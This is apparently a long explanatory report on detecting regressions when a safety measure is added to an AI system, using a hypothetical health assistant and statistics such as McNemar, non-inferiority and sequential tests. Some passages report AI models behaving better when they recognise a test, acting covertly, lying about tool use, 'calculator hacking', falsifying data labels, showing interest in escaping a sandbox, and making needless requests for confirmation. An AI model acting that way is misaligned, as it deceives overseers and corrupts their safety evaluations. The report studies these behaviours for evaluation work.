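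The researchers tested whether the method finds real differences by planting some. They instructed a second copy of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to answer like a person with a certain trait, such as an interest in music or a belief in Hinduism. They did this four times for each of 36 traits, and searched for each trait using only questions about the other 35. In one case, a question about same-sex attraction was enough to reveal the trait, because the baseline answered as a neutral AI while the altered copy cited the Vedas.

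The method recovered the planted trait in every run. On average, 65% of the topics revealed it. This is also direct evidence of how far one instruction can reach, though an instruction to adopt a personality is much broader than a line about poisons. The average conceals large differences:

| Planted trait | Topics that revealed it |
|---|---|
| Wants to influence the world | 88% |
| Believes in Confucianism | 87% |
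| Interested in music | 64% |
| Supports gun rights | 46% |
| Opposes LGBTQ rights | 10% |

The model rarely expressed the last trait, probably because its own training discouraged it. By contrast, it expressed support for gun rights mainly when a question involved related issues.

"Recovered in every run" is a lenient standard, because one matching description among as many as 35 was enough. The 65% is also approximate, because another language model judged the matches, and it agreed with two human raters 83% and 77% of the time. The humans agreed with each other 77% of the time.

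### Distilled, edited and unlearned models

Pope and colleagues then compared three pairs of small open-weight models. One model had learned from the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a process called distillation. Another had received ten factual edits with ROME. The third had gone through unlearning to remove its knowledge of Harry Potter. The table gives the average number of descriptions that passed the blind test for each set of prompts:

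| Change | Statements about personality and values (of 135) | Openings of Wikipedia sentences (of 50) | Questions that invite misconceptions (of 15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation | 108 | 25.3 | 12.7 |
| Editing | 41 | 37.3 | 12.7 |
| Unlearning | 0 | 10 | 0.7 |

Distillation had the broadest effects. The distilled model reasoned step by step and stayed closer to the question. It also described itself more often as an AI, accepted human oversight more readily and rejected harm more consistently, although the training was meant to teach reasoning. Pope and colleagues suspect that these habits came from DeepSeek's own alignment training. Less predictably, the model sometimes introduced the Chinese government's framing of an issue.

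The edited model is the most instructive case for a retrofit because the intended change was so small. One edit made the model answer that the theatre director Abel Seyler was living in Tirana, Albania, when he died. The edits raised accuracy on the ten target questions from 36% to 98%. Answers to a conventional yes-or-no personality test barely changed, shifting by about 1.5 percentage points on average.

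In longer answers, however, the edited model often drifted into politics. When asked to complete sentences about actors, it described the actors as exiles, political prisoners or assassination victims, often with a connection to Albania or the Soviet Union. The description of this difference had an AUC of 0.88 on its own topic. The edited model also tended to answer personal questions in the style of a psychological questionnaire, perhaps because the edits used a structured question format.

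Pope and colleagues also report, on weaker evidence, that the edited model was more willing to justify harm and deception. A description of the model's greater interest in escaping a sandbox had an AUC of 0.58 on its own topic and 0.49, no better than chance, on others. An owner who sees such a result should test that behaviour directly before deciding whether to withdraw the edit.

Anyone who used only the prompts about personality and values would have seen no change in the unlearned model. The sentence openings showed that it had become slightly worse at general knowledge. It left blanks, gave vague answers and made more factual mistakes about people and religions unrelated to Harry Potter. The differences were mild, with a highest AUC of 0.64. Even so, after removing knowledge about poisons, the health assistant's owner should check for this kind of damage with questions about ordinary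 medicines.

### What the search can miss

The method finds only differences that its prompts bring out, and it is likely to miss rare ones. If the candidate gives a dangerous dose in one answer out of 1,000, the 20 answers that the proposing model reads will include such an answer only about 2% of the time, and the model will almost never propose a difference that it has not seen. The experiments also used only replies to a single message, each at most 112 tokens long, so they would have missed a fault that appears late in a long conversation.

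An accepted description can be partly wrong. In the example about doctors and doses, the scoring model might tell the systems apart only by how often they recommend a doctor, so the description would pass even if the candidate gave just as many exact doses as before. The owner has to split the description into separate claims and test each one.

The choice of scoring model matters most when the change is subtle. Pope and colleagues repeated the comparisons with three different models in that role. These are the average numbers of accepted descriptions per set of prompts:

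| Scoring model | Distillation | Editing | Unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 52.7 | 29.3 | 3.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 53.3 | 14.0 | 0.3 |
| GPT-5 nano | 44.7 | 16.7 | 0.7 |

All three found the most differences after distillation and the fewest after unlearning. But with Gemini or GPT-5 nano, about half of the editing results and nearly all of the unlearning results disappeared. So when a search finds nothing, the scoring model may just have been too weak.

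The search is cheap enough to repeat with a second scoring model. Proposing and testing each description cost about 9 cents in fees, or $18 for all 200 in one comparison. These figures exclude the cost of producing the answers, which numbered between 16,000 and 82,000 for each change and set of prompts.

Once a search has found a harmful side effect, the owner can add it to the regression suite as a new requirement. OpenAI similarly builds fixed tests for failures it has already seen. But a longer list of requirements can make a judge model more lenient. *Aligning Judge Models to be Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (Liao, Nadeem and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that could have come from the health assistant. An AI told a user that melatonin is generally safe for a 10-year-old and suggested trying it for a few weeks, without mentioning a doctor. When Claude Haiku 5.5 checked this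 answer against only a rule against regulated advice, it found a violation. When it checked the same answer against OpenAI's whole Model Spec, which contains that rule, it found none.

Liao and colleagues found that, in every judge they tested, this inconsistency grew with the number of rules. Suppose the owner judged the baseline against 20 rules in the spring and judges the candidate against 40 now. The candidate may appear to break fewer rules because the list is longer. The owner can avoid this by judging both systems again, one rule at a time. Clearer rules and further training of the judge helped reliably, but asking the judge to reason in a structured way did not.

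### Comparing the models' internal states

Everything in Pope and colleagues' method depends on what the models write. **Model diffing** compares what happens inside them. The simplest version gives both models the same stored text, records their internal states at the same layer and token, and subtracts:

d = h_C − h_B

A more elaborate version trains a third, smaller network to describe both models' internal states with one shared list of features. Researchers then look for features that only one of the models uses. Like comparing probabilities on stored answers, both versions avoid sampling noise. They may also reveal a difference before it is large enough to change an answer.

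Internal comparisons could become more important as models write down less of their reasoning. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and warns that reading outputs may catch fewer problems as a result. His team once aimed mainly for a full account of how models work, but now prioritizes research that can help with safety within 6 to 18 months. Until a full account exists, the owner can use an internal comparison to find leads, but not to certify that everything else is unchanged.

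Like a divergence between probabilities, d does not show whether an answer got worse. Someone has to work out what the difference represents, then check its effect on actual answers, for example with the blind test. The owner also needs access to both models' internal states, which providers of rented models seldom give. The comparison still depends on the text used. If all the stored questions are about paracetamol, it will not detect a change that appears only in questions about insulin.

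## How many tests it takes to detect a change

The drift statistic, like any other test result, means little unless the owner of the health assistant also compares two runs of the baseline. If the candidate differs from the baseline no more than those two runs differ from each other, the owner has no grounds to credit or blame the safety measure for the difference.

### The unchanged system against itself

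Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) made such a comparison at Amazon in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, using a small Llama model and 25,282 benchmark questions. Between two identical runs, 1.3% of the verdicts (about 330) changed. Roughly as many changed for the better as for the worse, so the overall score moved by only 0.02 percentage points. Changing the hardware or serving software, which should make no difference under exact arithmetic, changed 2.4% to 2.8% of the verdicts.

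Noise varies widely between models. *DecoyCount* (2026), a test of how models count objects in images, ran every model three times under each condition. The standard deviation of the scores averaged 0.70 points, so two single runs must differ by about 1.96 × √2 × 0.70 ≈ 1.9 points to count as different. But the standard deviation was 0.19 points for GPT-6 Astra in one condition and 2.47 for Kimi K3 in another, so an owner can't rely on a noise figure measured on a different model. Two or three runs also give only a rough estimate of the noise, as *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type* (2026) acknowledges of its own two-run measurement.

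Repeating a test should include repeating the grading, because an AI grader can give the same material different scores. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) reports a grader that scored identical material at 0.49 the first time and 0.41 the second.

Safety retraining needs a further control because training is also random. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes retraining a model with only the seed changed, which altered the starting values and the order of the examples. The resulting variation was roughly twice the ordinary sampling error. An owner who plans to deploy one particular retrained model can just test that model, but would have to retrain several times to learn whether the new training examples caused the improvement.

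### New prompts or more answers

Suppose a test has n prompts and the system answers each one k times. The variance of the average score is

Var = (σ_b² + σ_w² / k) / n

Here σ_b² is the variance between prompts, because some are harder than others, and σ_w² is the variance between answers to the same prompt. Adding prompts shrinks both terms, while adding answers per prompt shrinks only the second.

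Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, the statistical guidance that much later work builds on, gives an example in which the chance of a good answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across prompts. Then σ_b² is 1/12 and σ_w² is 1/6. The standard error, the typical distance between the measured average and the true one, comes out as follows:

| Prompts | Answers to each | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
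| 1,000 | 1 | 1.6 points |
| 1,000 | 4 | 1.1 points |
| 1,000 | Unlimited | 0.9 points |
| 4,000 | 1 | 0.8 points |

So 4,000 different prompts are better than any number of answers to the same 1,000.

Repeats can help even less than this. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran 16 models five times on each of 99 programming problems, at a temperature of 0.3. In about 80% of cases, a model passed a problem on all five runs or failed it on all five. For the median model, unlimited repeats would have narrowed the uncertainty about its score by only 14%. Treating each model's 495 runs as separate problems made the intervals about half as wide as they should have been for predicting performance on new problems.

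New prompts cost more than repeats, however, since someone has to write them. If a prompt costs c_p and an answer costs c_g, the most economical number of answers per prompt is

k = √(σ_w² c_p / (σ_b² c_g))

Suppose an expert needs 30 minutes to write a medical question with its correct answer and two minutes to judge each reply. With the variances from the programming test, the formula gives a figure of two replies per question.

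Repeats help more when the owner compares two systems on the same prompts. A hard prompt lowers both scores, so its difficulty mostly cancels out, and σ_b² now measures only how much the true difference between the systems varies from prompt to prompt. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared many thousands of pairs of models and found that variation between answers to the same prompt was usually larger than σ_b². On a test of 164 programming problems, the smallest detectable difference was about 8 points with one answer per problem and 2 to 4 points after averaging many. For a fixed number of answers, new prompts are still at least as good as repeats. But if a safety measure has much the same effect on every prompt, the two are almost equally good, and repeats take less work.

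Prompts must also be independent. Ten rewordings of the question about paracetamol are closer to one prompt than to ten. On a reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found that accounting for this grouping tripled the standard error.

Lowering the temperature reduces the noise, but it hides rare answers and can distort the score. For example, if a model's chance of answering correctly ranges evenly from one third to 1 across the questions of a true-or-false test, it scores 67% on average at normal temperature. At temperature 0 it always gives its more likely answer and scores 75%, but users who get its answers at normal temperature would see no improvement.

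### A paired comparison of 1,000 prompts

Suppose the owner adds the line about poisons to the instructions and gives both versions the same 1,000 ordinary questions. People who don't know which version wrote each answer mark it as good or bad:

| | Candidate good | Candidate bad |
|---|---|---|
| **Baseline good** | 870 | 30 |
| **Baseline bad** | 18 | 82 |

The baseline gave 900 good answers and the candidate 888, a net loss of 1.2 percentage points. If b is the number of questions that got worse and c the number that got better, the standard error of this difference is

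√(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n = √(48 − 0.144) / 1,000 ≈ 0.69 points

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, from a loss of 2.6 points to a gain of 0.2. If the owner treated the paired scores as coming from two unrelated sets of questions, the interval would be twice as wide, from a loss of 3.9 points to a gain of 1.5.

McNemar's test asks whether the 48 changed verdicts split more unevenly than chance would explain:

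(b − c)² / (b + c) = 12² / 48 = 3

This corresponds to a p-value of about 0.08. If the instruction made answers worse as often as it made them better, a split at least this uneven would occur in about 8% of tests. Kübler and colleagues recommend an exact version of the test that measures only worsening, which gives about 0.06 here. Both values are above the conventional limit of 0.05.

With more questions, the method can detect very small losses. When Kübler and colleagues stored part of the small Llama model's working data with less precision, its score fell by 0.79 points over all 25,282 questions. Under a common rule of thumb, any drop below 2 points is negligible, but this one had a p-value of 0.00002. Another compressed version of the model changed almost as many verdicts (8.7% compared with 9.0%) without a significant loss, so counting changed verdicts is a poor substitute for checking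 whether they changed for better or worse.

They also say their method can detect a drop of 0.3 points with confidence, but the evidence for this is weaker. They ran three tests on a larger model, and the lowest p-value was 0.025. Multiplying it by three to correct for the number of tests gives 0.075.

Since only changed verdicts affect McNemar's test, Kübler and colleagues suggest removing questions whose verdicts are unlikely to change. They ran a model ten times on a set of about 12,000 questions and dropped those it always got right or always got wrong. This nearly halved the set while keeping 86% to 89% of the changed verdicts in two later comparisons. In a safety test, however, this shortcut could drop a request for a poison because the baseline refused it all ten times, and the test would then miss the change if the candidate started to answer it.

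### Why "no significant difference" does not prove safety

The owner could truthfully report that the new instruction made no statistically significant difference, even though the data are also compatible with a loss of 2.6 points, or 26,000 worse answers among a million messages. A smaller test would have been even more likely to find no significant difference, so owners judged by this standard benefit from testing less.

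To show that a change is acceptable, the owner needs a **non-inferiority test**. The owner first sets a margin, the largest tolerable loss, and the candidate passes only if the whole 95% interval for the loss is below that margin. With a margin of 2 points, the candidate fails because its interval extends to a loss of 2.6 points. The results on the 1,000 questions therefore don't show whether the instruction did damage.

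If the owner tested 10,000 questions and the same proportions held, the candidate would do worse than the baseline on 300 and better on 180. The interval would run from a loss of 1.6 points to a loss of 0.8, so the candidate would be clearly worse overall but still pass the non-inferiority test.

*Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation* (2026) applies this distinction in its experiments. One experiment had no equivalence margin, so the paper reports an interval that included zero as "no detectable incremental effect, not equivalence". For the next, the researchers set a margin of 2 points either way beforehand and required the whole interval to lie inside it to count as equivalence.

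### Choosing the margin

The 2-point margin in this example is a round number with no medical justification, and real margins are often no better justified. Kübler and colleagues call the 2-point rule of thumb arbitrary, and Chishti and colleagues chose their margin by intuition.

A better way to set the margin is to start from the harm the safety measure prevents. Suppose the new instruction prevents 500 harmful answers a month, and the doctors who advise the owner consider one harmful answer as bad as 20 needlessly vague ones. The instruction then does more good than harm as long as it makes fewer than 10,000 of the million answers needlessly vague, so the margin should be at most 1 percentage point. The figure of 20 is a value judgement that more testing can't supply, but it is easier to discuss than a margin alone, and it lets other people see the basis for the decision.

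The margin should also depend on how serious the harm is. Two percentage points may be tolerable for answers that are a little too long, but not for wrong doses, where it would mean 20 more errors in every 1,000 answers. Small permitted losses can add up over many changes, which is another reason to keep margins tight.

The system's owner usually sets the margin. People responsible for a launch date have an incentive to make it wide, and could choose one after seeing the results so that the candidate passes. The owner should at least write the margin down before the test. For a health assistant, it would be better if doctors who aren't responsible for the launch set it.

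### Harms too rare to sample

Suppose a test finds no harmful answers at all. If the true rate of harm is p, the chance of n clean answers in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that would still produce this result at least 5% of the time satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 / n

By the **rule of three**, a system could meet a requirement to give the correct dose in all 200 test questions about children and still be wrong 1.5% of the time.

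If the owner wants at most five harmful answers in a million messages, it takes about 600,000 trials with no harmful answer to exclude a higher rate. If one trial produces a harmful answer, the total needed rises to about 950,000. The trials must be independent, so asking 600 questions 1,000 times each is not enough. If a judge model wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, people would have to check 6,000 false alarms, which would take 200 hours at two minutes each.

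Comparing two versions is harder still. To detect a change from rate p₁ to rate p₂ with 80% power, meaning that the test would find a real change of this size four times out of five, each version must write about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

answers. The factor 7.85 combines the 80% power with a 5% chance of a false alarm. If harm rises from 1 to 2 in 10,000, n is about 235,000 per version. The health assistant would give 100 more harmful answers every month, but a test of 10,000 ordinary messages would probably find only one or two with either version.

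### Targeted and adversarial tests

The owner can get by with far fewer tests by testing on the kinds of messages that cause failures. If all the harmful answers come from the 0.1% of messages that are harmful requests, a rate of 1 in 10,000 across all messages is 10% on those requests. Detecting a rise from 10% to 20% takes only about 200 answers per version.

A small targeted test can be informative. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) compared older and newer models from nine product families on the same 40 scenarios. The rate of misconduct fell in five of the newer models and rose in four. The largest increases were 22.8 percentage points for Grok and 14.9 for GPT, and both 95% intervals excluded zero.

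The researchers chose situations in which misconduct was likely, so these rates are not rates of failure in use. To estimate the rate in use, the owner would have to know how often such situations arise. If 1 message in 1,000 resembles the test, a 10% failure rate on the test means 100 harmful answers per million messages, but if 1 in 10,000 does, it means 10. The estimate is even less certain for adversarial tests, because real attackers may behave differently from testers.

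Adversarial tests can also make a useless measure look effective. Suppose testers collect 100 requests that got past the baseline once, and the baseline fails on each of them half the time. A candidate with a useless measure would refuse about 50 of them on the next run, just as the baseline would. If the owner tested only the candidate, the measure would seem to have fixed half the problem. The owner should run the baseline again on the same requests and compare the candidate with that second run.

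Risk also depends on the number of attempts. If a system gives a harmful answer 1% of the time, a parent who asks once faces a 1% risk, but an attacker who tries 50 times has a 39% chance of succeeding at least once. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026), a study of security in code that models write, compared versions by whether a single program was secure and by whether at least one of 50 was. Some changes between versions were significant only on the second measure. The owner should decide which measure fits each harm before looking at the results.

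### Many behaviours at once

To check that a safety measure changed nothing else, the owner has to test many behaviours. If they run 20 independent tests at the 5% significance level and nothing else has changed, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

The **Holm correction** limits this chance to 5%. The tester sorts the p-values, compares the smallest with 0.05/20, the next with 0.05/19 and so on, and stops at the first one above its threshold. This correction is stricter than the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure that Pope and colleagues used. Chandrahas (2026) reanalysed a public ranking of nine models with *evalci*, a free software library for such comparisons. After correction for all 36 possible pairs, three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant.

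The choice of basic method also matters, especially for small tests. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) compares eight prompts for a small dialogue model, or 28 pairs. One common method, a form of bootstrap that estimates uncertainty by resampling the same data many times, showed a difference between equally good prompts 12% of the time instead of 5%. Correcting for the number of pairs reduced these false alarms, but at least one of the 28 intervals still missed the true difference about 90% of the time.

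In a safety retrofit, correcting for many tests protects against false alarms but makes real regressions harder to detect. No correction is needed if the candidate must pass a separate non-inferiority test for each behaviour, because one lucky result is then not enough to pass. However, harmless changes often fail under this rule. If a harmless candidate has an 80% chance of passing each of 20 independent tests, it has a 1% chance of passing them all. Raising the chance for each test to 99% brings the overall chance to 82%, but takes about 2.3 times as many prompts per test.

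Kübler and colleagues suggest combining results instead. Pooling all the changed verdicts works best when a change does a little damage everywhere, while testing the largest drop works best when the damage is limited to one area. Safety measures can cause either kind of damage, so the owner probably needs both tests.

### Stopping early

An owner who pays for every answer will want to stop as soon as the result looks clear. If the owner checks after every 100 prompts and stops when the p-value is below 0.05, the chance of a false alarm over ten checks rises from 5% to about 19%. Likewise, stopping as soon as the loss looks small enough lets too many harmful changes through. *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* (2026) describes early stopping as routine in tests of rented models, because of budget limits, withdrawn models or interim results.

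Some tests remain valid however often the owner checks the results. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, explains them as bets against the assumption that nothing is wrong. In the example with 1,000 questions, a gambler would start with 1 unit of money and stake a quarter of the current sum on "worse" each time a verdict changes. The sum is multiplied by 1.25 if the answer got worse and by 0.75 if it got better.

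If the two are equally likely, the bets are fair, and the chance that the sum ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The owner can therefore stop and report a regression whenever it does, with at most a 5% chance of a false alarm. After 30 worse and 18 better answers, the sum is

1.25³⁰ × 0.75¹⁸ ≈ 4.6

This is some evidence of damage, but not enough. If the same proportions continued, the sum would pass 20 after roughly 2,000 questions. A test with a size fixed in advance would need only about 1,100, so when the effect is small, being able to stop at any time means using more questions.

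*An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) describes a test of this type for models that someone has retrained or otherwise altered. The owner can set a tolerance to ignore shifts too small to matter. In case studies of toxicity and translation, the test detected changes with hundreds of prompts, far fewer than the 235,000 answers needed for a rare harm, presumably because the shifts were much larger.

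### AgentAssay

Repeated testing is most expensive for AI agents, because each run can take many steps. Bhardwaj (2026), in *AgentAssay*, estimates that a complex run on a leading model costs $5 to $15. At that price, checking one change by running 50 scenarios 100 times each would cost $25,000 to $75,000.

AgentAssay, which Bhardwaj published in March 2026, is a free testing framework meant to reduce this cost. Its verdict is pass, fail or inconclusive. Suppose an agent must succeed at least 85% of the time. With 45 successes in 50 runs, the 95% interval runs from 79% to 96%, so the verdict is inconclusive. With 180 successes in 200, the lower end is just above 85%, so the agent passes. If the verdict is inconclusive, a person reviews the release.

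To save runs, the framework uses the **sequential probability ratio test**, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. It compares two possibilities, for example that an agent succeeds 90% of the time or only 80%. The software keeps a running total:

- Each success adds ln(0.8/0.9) ≈ −0.12.
- Each failure adds ln(0.2/0.1) ≈ +0.69.
- The agent passes if the total falls to −2.25 and fails if it rises to +2.89.

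These limits allow a 5% chance of failing a good agent and a 10% chance of passing a bad one. An agent that succeeds on every run passes after 20. If the true success rate is exactly 90% or 80%, the test takes about 54 runs on average.

AgentAssay can also reduce each run to a **behavioural fingerprint** of 14 numbers, such as how often the agent used each tool, how many steps it took and what it cost. A statistical test then compares the average fingerprints of two versions of the agent. This can reveal a change even if both complete every task.

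Bhardwaj tried the framework on five models and three kinds of task: shopping, customer support and programming. The experiments took 7,605 runs and cost $227. The main comparison used four of the models and gave these averages:

| Method | New runs per check | Cost per check | Checks that detected a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed number of runs | 100 | $0.287 | 0% |
| Sequential test | 22 | $0.064 | 0% |
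| Sequential test with fingerprints | 20.3 | $0.059 | 86% |
| Full system, using stored runs | 0 | $0 | 94% |

The sequential test's 78% saving is close to the best case, because every agent succeeded on every run and the test always stopped after 22 runs. An agent that sometimes fails would need more. The runs were also short and cost a fraction of a cent each, so the experiments did not test the framework on the long, expensive runs that motivate it.

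No success rate fell in these experiments, so the pass-or-fail tests correctly detected no regression. Bhardwaj nevertheless presents the last column as evidence that fingerprints detect regressions that pass-or-fail tests miss. The fingerprints did detect differences in behaviour, but it isn't clear how many of them mattered, because Bhardwaj was still preparing experiments with planted faults. When an owner adds a safety measure, a fingerprint test may also flag the change in behaviour that the owner wanted.

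The full system's cost is zero because it analyses stored runs. A new version has no stored runs yet, so, as Bhardwaj acknowledges, testing it always requires some live runs.

For automatic checks before a release, Bhardwaj recommends at most 30 runs per scenario, enough to detect a drop of 15 points or more. This is a sensible way to catch an agent that a new permission limit has badly broken, but 30 runs are much too few to detect rare harms. A failure rate of 13% is still compatible with 22 runs without a failure.

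## Testing on real conversations, before and after release

Even a test of 10,000 questions will mislead the health assistant's owner if the questions are unlike the ones parents ask. Owners therefore often pass a change through several stages, each closer to real use than the one before:

| Stage | What the candidate answers | Who sees its answers |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed test suite | Questions that testers wrote or chose | Testers |
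| Replay | Past conversations | Testers |
| Shadow mode | Current messages, which the baseline also answers | Testers |
| Staged release | A share of current messages | A share of the users |
| Full release with monitoring | All messages | All users |
| Withdrawal | None | Nobody |

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends a similar order for software that controls networks, and says the owner should test both monitoring and withdrawal before full release.

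A fixed test suite is easy to repeat and normally puts no user at risk, although OpenAI's Hugging Face incident showed that tests of capable agents can harm outsiders. The suite's main weakness is that it covers only situations somebody thought of. The model may also be able to tell that it is being tested.

### Models that recognise a test

If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, its test results are a poor guide to how it treats users. Let a be the share of test questions that the model recognises as a test, t its rate of harmful answers to those questions, and u its rate on the rest. The tester measures

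m = a t + (1 − a) u

Suppose that t is 0 and u is 10% for both the baseline and the candidate. If the baseline recognises 20% of the test questions and the candidate recognises 60%, their measured rates are 8% and 4%. Users would still get harmful answers 10% of the time, because their messages are not tests, even though the measured rate has halved. Safety retraining could raise the recognition rate by teaching the model what tests look like. Adding a filter is less likely to cause this problem because it doesn't change how often the model recognises a test.

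There is direct evidence that recognising a test can change a model's behaviour. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) recounts experiments by OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception. The model acted covertly more often when the researchers suppressed its reasoning about being tested, and less often when they inserted such reasoning.

Other results are mixed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites a study of open-weight reasoning models in which adding or removing statements about being tested had at most small effects on the answers. It also cites evidence that models may behave more safely because of what they learned about tests during training, even if they never mention a test. Searching a model's written reasoning for the word "test" is therefore not enough to rule out this effect. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*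 (2026), which covers 37 open models, argues that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness the testers measured.

Current models often show signs of knowing they are being tested. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Apollo Research reports that Astra's reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at high reasoning effort and 50.6% at maximum effort, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at high effort. Astra rarely misbehaved in these tests. In one, it falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. But Apollo had only three days for testing, and it concluded that these low rates were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way. thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding in November that the next version showed more signs of awareness than Astra.

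### Replay and OpenAI's deployment simulation

Replay avoids many of the clues that give a test away, because real users wrote the messages. It also covers questions that no tester would have thought to write. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tested whether replay can forecast how often a new model will misbehave. Their method has five steps:

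1. Take a random sample of past conversations with an earlier model and cut each one off after a user's message.
2. Have the candidate write the next answer.
3. Search the new answers automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that are not yet on the list.
4. Have a grader model label each answer for every kind of misbehaviour on the list. The share of answers with each label is the forecast. Freeze the forecast and the grader's instructions.
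5. After release, give the same grader the new model's real answers and compare the rates.

The researchers, all at OpenAI, used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 and four models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as harassment, advice on violent crime and lying about tool use. The data came only from users who let OpenAI use their conversations to improve its models. The sample left out business customers and conversations with attached files, so the results may not hold for those.

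These are some of the forecasts for GPT-5.4, as cases per 100,000 answers:

| Misbehaviour | Real rate, GPT-5.2 | Forecast, GPT-5.4 | Real rate, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
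| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast in the first row was only 4% too low, even though the rate tripled. The worst forecast is in the last row, for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. That forecast was 21 times too low, and it predicted a decrease when the actual rate more than tripled.

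OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5 across all the models and kinds of misbehaviour. If the real rate were 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be 15 or 6.7 in 100,000. Such forecasts are accurate enough to separate common problems from rare ones, but too rough to check whether a safety measure has reduced harm by a fifth.

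### Comparisons with simpler forecasts

OpenAI's usual test uses difficult prompts from real conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. Williams and colleagues compared this test with the simulation on nine kinds of forbidden content, checking which better predicted whether the rate of each kind would rise or fall. In the 13 cases where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 12 times (92%) and the difficult prompts did so 7 times (54%).

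Part of this gap comes from one category, extremism. None of the four models produced extremist content on the difficult prompts, so those prompts predicted no change and counted as wrong all three times. Excluding extremism, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and the difficult prompts in 7 of 10. Only 4 of the 13 cases concern GPT-5.4, and the others are from earlier releases, which the researchers studied afterwards.

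The other rival was the plain forecast that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. The simulation did not beat it overall. Williams and colleagues scored each forecast p with

L = −[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)] / N

where K is the number of misbehaving answers among N real ones. A lower L is better, because it means that the forecast made the actual count less surprising. The simulation had the lower score for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but its average score was slightly worse. The p-value was 0.66, so if the two methods were equally good, the simulation would do at least this well about two times in three. The calculator failure accounts for most of the deficit, but the plain forecast would have stayed narrowly ahead without it.

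Many rates hardly changed between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, so a forecast of no change was often nearly right. The simulation came closer than that forecast in 8 of the 11 cases where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 where it changed less. These figures support using the simulation to look for large changes. However, nobody knows before a release which rates will change, so an owner can't be sure whether a forecast of a large increase is right.

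Williams and colleagues registered their first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out, and replaced them on 20 April after making the simulation more realistic. The new forecasts came after the release, but nobody on the team had yet looked at the outcomes, so the outcomes could not have influenced them. After seeing the results, the researchers corrected two mistakes in the rival forecasts. For the comparison with the rates estimated from difficult prompts, the p-value for doing better was 0.13 with the original forecasts, 0.006 with the revised ones and 0.047 after the corrections. The researchers say that the last figure is not a confirmation.

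The grader may also make the forecasts look more accurate than they are. If it flags some harmless answers at a steady rate, those false alarms appear in both the forecast and the outcome and bring the two numbers closer together.

### Where the errors came from

A forecast can fail because the simulation differs from the real service, or because users' conversations have changed since the old ones took place. Williams and colleagues separated the two by also replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. Let F be the forecast from GPT-5.2's conversations, S the rate in this same-model replay, and P the real rate. Then

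F / P = (F / S) × (S / P)

The first ratio on the right measures the effect of changed conversations, and the second measures the effect of an unrealistic test environment. These effects can cancel, so the forecast would be exactly right by luck if one ratio were 2 and the other 0.5.

Most of the largest errors came from the environment. With a perfect environment, the worst error would have been about 2.5-fold instead of 21-fold. The researchers suspect the main cause was their use of different software from the real service to generate the replayed answers, which they have since corrected. An owner who can run the replay on the service's own software, with the same instructions and settings, should avoid much of this error.

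The study also found that the rate of a typical kind of misbehaviour varied more over the weeks of one model's deployment than it changed between that model and the next. For the misbehaviours with the largest variation, the change between models was greater. OpenAI updated the system prompts during these deployments, which may explain some of the drift. The health assistant's owner should therefore be wary of comparing the month before a new filter with the month after it. Replaying the most recent conversations probably helps too.

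### Rare and new misbehaviour

OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. If a behaviour occurs at that rate, a sample of 200,000 messages would contain one case on average, and none 37% of the time. The health assistant handles a million messages a month, so this limit corresponds to five cases a month, which would be too many if they involved fatal doses. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling more of the risky conversations and correcting for it in the estimate. For the health assistant, that could mean replaying every stored question about overdoses but only one in a hundred of the others.

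The automatic search for unlisted problems would have found calculator hacking before GPT-5.1's release. This was the only new kind of misbehaviour the researchers knew of in the period, and it was fairly common, so the result is little evidence of whether the search would find subtler faults.

### Replaying conversations that use tools

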